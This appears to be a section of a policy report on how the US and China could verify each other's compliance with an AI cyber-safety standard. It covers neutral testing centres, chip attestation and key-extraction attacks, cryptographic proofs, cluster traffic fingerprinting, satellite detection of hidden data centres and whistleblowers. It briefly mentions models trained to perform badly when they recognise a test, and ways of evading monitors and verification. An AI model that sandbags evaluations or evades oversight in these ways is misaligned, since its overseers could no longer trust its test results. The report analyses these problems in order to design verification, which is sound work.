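Once an open-weight model is published, either government can check its declared score, though by then it is too late to stop the release. The two governments could also test the same published model separately and compare results, which would show whether their methods agree without revealing secrets about either country's models.

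Testing a closed model requires a site that neither side controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build, inspect and guard together. The developer would bring its model in encrypted form, and the other government would bring its secret test. The computers would run the test on the model and release only the result, perhaps just whether it was above or below a threshold. This would keep the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the side under inspection controls the room around them and everything that leaves it.

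Such a test proves that a particular file got a particular score with a particular budget, but not that the company sells the same model or has no better one. To connect the file to the product, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later check that the model in service has the same fingerprint, but they would need access to the company's machines.

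No such data centre exists. The nearest thing so far is a small trial in which the UK's AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran safety tests without exposing confidential material. Testing a model on a cyber range is harder than asking it a list of questions, because the model needs tools, a network and many hours of computing. The neutral machines would have to contain all of that, and in 2026 several laboratories failed to contain such tests in their own buildings.

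The scheme could also fail if a developer brought a weaker version of its model, or one trained to do badly when it recognises the test. The governments might never agree on a country to host the test. A single-word result reveals little about the model, but it also gives the other side no way to detect a flawed test, such as one with too small a budget.

### Chips that report what they ran

Some AI chips can produce a signed statement of which program they ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version. The chip then uses the key to sign a record of the program and data involved, which an outsider can check. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps the data encrypted while the chip works on it, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

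If the chip is secure, its statement proves that a certain program ran on that chip. A developer could use this to show that it had run the agreed test on the agreed model. The statement doesn't cover work on other chips.

Nvidia already sells chips with these features, and Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions. Companies designed the features mainly to protect customers' data from outsiders and cloud providers. But under an agreement between states, the chip's owner might try to cheat, and it would have the chip in its own building and years to work on it. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that recent Intel processors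 use to sign their statements.

Ansari therefore lists chip statements as needing more research before governments could rely on them. The implementations Ansari reviewed worked on single chips, while a large training run uses thousands, although Nvidia had promised broader support. New metering hardware, which would count a chip's calculations, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Replacing existing chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million new H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would cost $120 billion.

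Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware. This is more realistic, but inspectors would still have to examine the chips regularly.

The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The US government would be unlikely to trust statements from Huawei chips either. Chip statements are therefore more promising for use between a company and its own government than for China to check on the United States.

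Checking where a chip is would be simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as nearly ready. Location checks could expose smuggled chips, but they would not show what programs a chip is running.

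### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that the model with a certain fingerprint scored below the threshold on a certain test, without showing the model to anyone. If the mathematics and software were sound, an inspector wouldn't need to trust the developer, its chips or a neutral building.

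Such a proof is hard to produce for a frontier model because it takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, and the model's calculations are already enormous. Ansari cites a 2023 judgement by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that the method was too inefficient for checking large training runs. It may become practical sooner for smaller claims. A whole attack on a cyber range would be especially hard to prove, because the proof would also have to cover the ordinary programs and simulated network that the model works with.

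Shavit suggested spot checks instead. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random and repeat that part of the training on a computer both sides trust, to check whether the result is nearly the same. This takes much less computing, but researchers have found ways to fake such records and are still working on defences. Ansari says this method also needs more research.

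*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a data centre's cables. It proposes a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting government, while the developer would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and require the developer to produce the matching data at a secure facility, where a program would check it. An optical splitter would let the developer see everything the device sends out, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

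Sampling digital records costs inspectors far less than sampling buildings. By the same formula used for site visits, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

The device is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it wouldn't directly stop the job itself. It also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the results out on a drive, so guards would still have to search people at the door. The developer would also have to store everything its customers sent and received for as long as the agreement required, which those customers might not like.

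Nobody has yet built the device, which exists only as a published design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that governments might deploy equipment of this kind after as little as several months of focused work. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified at the time but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, warning that the strongest version, which would monitor traffic between individual chips, would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. A year later the leading idea was still a design. This supports the cautious view, although a lack of money and political interest could explain the delay just as well as technical difficulty.

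### Watching large computing sites

States can use satellites to look for data centres without asking permission. A site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be and still be found this way. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

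The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Electricity records wouldn't distinguish the container either, because it would use about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed if the owner actively hid the site, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

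Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and located about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those presumably belong to ordinary businesses.

Satellites and sales records show that a site exists and roughly how large it is, but not what it is used for. Software can help identify the work from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that it recognised AI training 95% of the time in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to disguise the work.

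This kind of monitoring is useful now for a rule about training new frontier models, because training usually takes thousands of chips for months. It is nearly useless for a rule about attacks, because running a model takes far fewer chips. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of about 16 H100s, so one container of 100 chips could hold six copies, each running many agents at once. A state could train a model openly for civilian use and then run a copy for its hackers in a building that would not stand out in satellite images.

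### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal violations that technical checks miss. A treaty could let employees report violations confidentially and give them regular meetings with inspectors, so that an employer couldn't easily keep them from talking to inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions in their accounts. Intelligence agencies already recruit informants and intercept messages without anyone's agreement. These are the only methods here that might reveal an undeclared model of any size, and none of them needs new technology.

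Whistleblowers are most likely to expose violations in large projects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. If each person who knew of a violation had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 76% with 287 people and about 5% with ten. Secretly training a new model takes a team closer to the larger size, while running a stolen or copied model takes one closer to the smaller. AI is also taking over more of the work, so even training may soon need fewer people.

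A government could defeat a whistleblower scheme by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. An employee of a secret state programme who told a foreign inspector about it would risk a long prison sentence in either country. China and the US would probably agree to protect people who report a company for breaking the standard, but not people who report the state.

A different weakness of intelligence is that agencies usually can't show their evidence without exposing the source, so the accused government can deny everything. Bessent's claim about a Chinese model and the French supermarkets has followed this pattern so far. Washington may learn through spying that Beijing has broken an agreement but have no way to convince other countries.

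Baker and colleagues suggest combining six independent "layers" of verification, so that a cheat has to defeat several at once: features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors for power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The layers reinforce each other because tampering with a chip takes people, any of whom might talk. But the study covers only computing that occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based methods or power sensors would reliably detect smaller uses, which would include most attacks with an existing model.

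### Ranking the requirements

The table ranks the duties a shared standard could include, from easiest to hardest to check with methods available in late 2026. The last row is a promise neither government has offered, and its absence affects how much the other duties are worth.

| Requirement | How the other side could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff an incident line day and night | Place test calls and time the answers | Whether staff would be candid in a real crisis |
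| Delay publishing the weights of the strongest models | Note the release date, then download and test the model | Weights that a developer shares privately |
| Check customers before giving them full attack abilities | Try to open accounts under false identities | Customers whom the state sends |
| Report flaws to software makers | Ask makers how many reports arrived and when | Flaws that the finder keeps |
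| Notify the other side of every serious incident | Compare notices with victims' records | Incidents that no victim noticed |
| Test closed models before release | Compare the declared score with what the public service can do | A model that performs well only without its safeguards |
| Guard weights to an agreed level | Mostly rely on the other government's word | Most failures, including thefts that nobody discovers |
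| Keep no undeclared model for attacks | Hope for an informant or a mistake | Almost everything |

Each country could see whether the other was breaching the duties near the top without entering its laboratories. If one country didn't answer a test call, the caller would know. If a government broke a promise to delay publishing a model's weights, the other would find out the same day because the weights would be public.

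Test purchases deserve more attention than they get. If a company's identity checks failed 5% of the time, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of exposing the problem, the same as the site inspections, and would cost very little. An American company that refuses all customers in China would turn away a Chinese tester for that reason alone, so the tester would have to pose as someone from a third country. The two governments would also need to agree in advance not to treat such attempts as hostile acts.

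Reports of flaws and incidents can be only partly verified, because outsiders can check what a government or company sends but not what it leaves out. Hugging Face's logs helped to confirm OpenAI's account of the July intrusion, and a Chinese victim's logs could likewise help to confirm an American notice of an incident.

Today the other side can catch only a crude lie about a closed model, such as a developer's declaration that the model can't complete a certain cyber range when ordinary customers find that it can. That check would not detect a false but plausible score if the model's safeguards held. A neutral data centre would improve verification more than any other single investment, and could move the requirement from near the bottom of the table to near the top.

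It would do little to help verify the last two rows of the table. A country can prove that one copy of a model is well secured, but not that nobody has already copied it. Each government also has a reason to keep the strongest model it can for its own intelligence services, and no method available or in development would reliably show that it had not done so.
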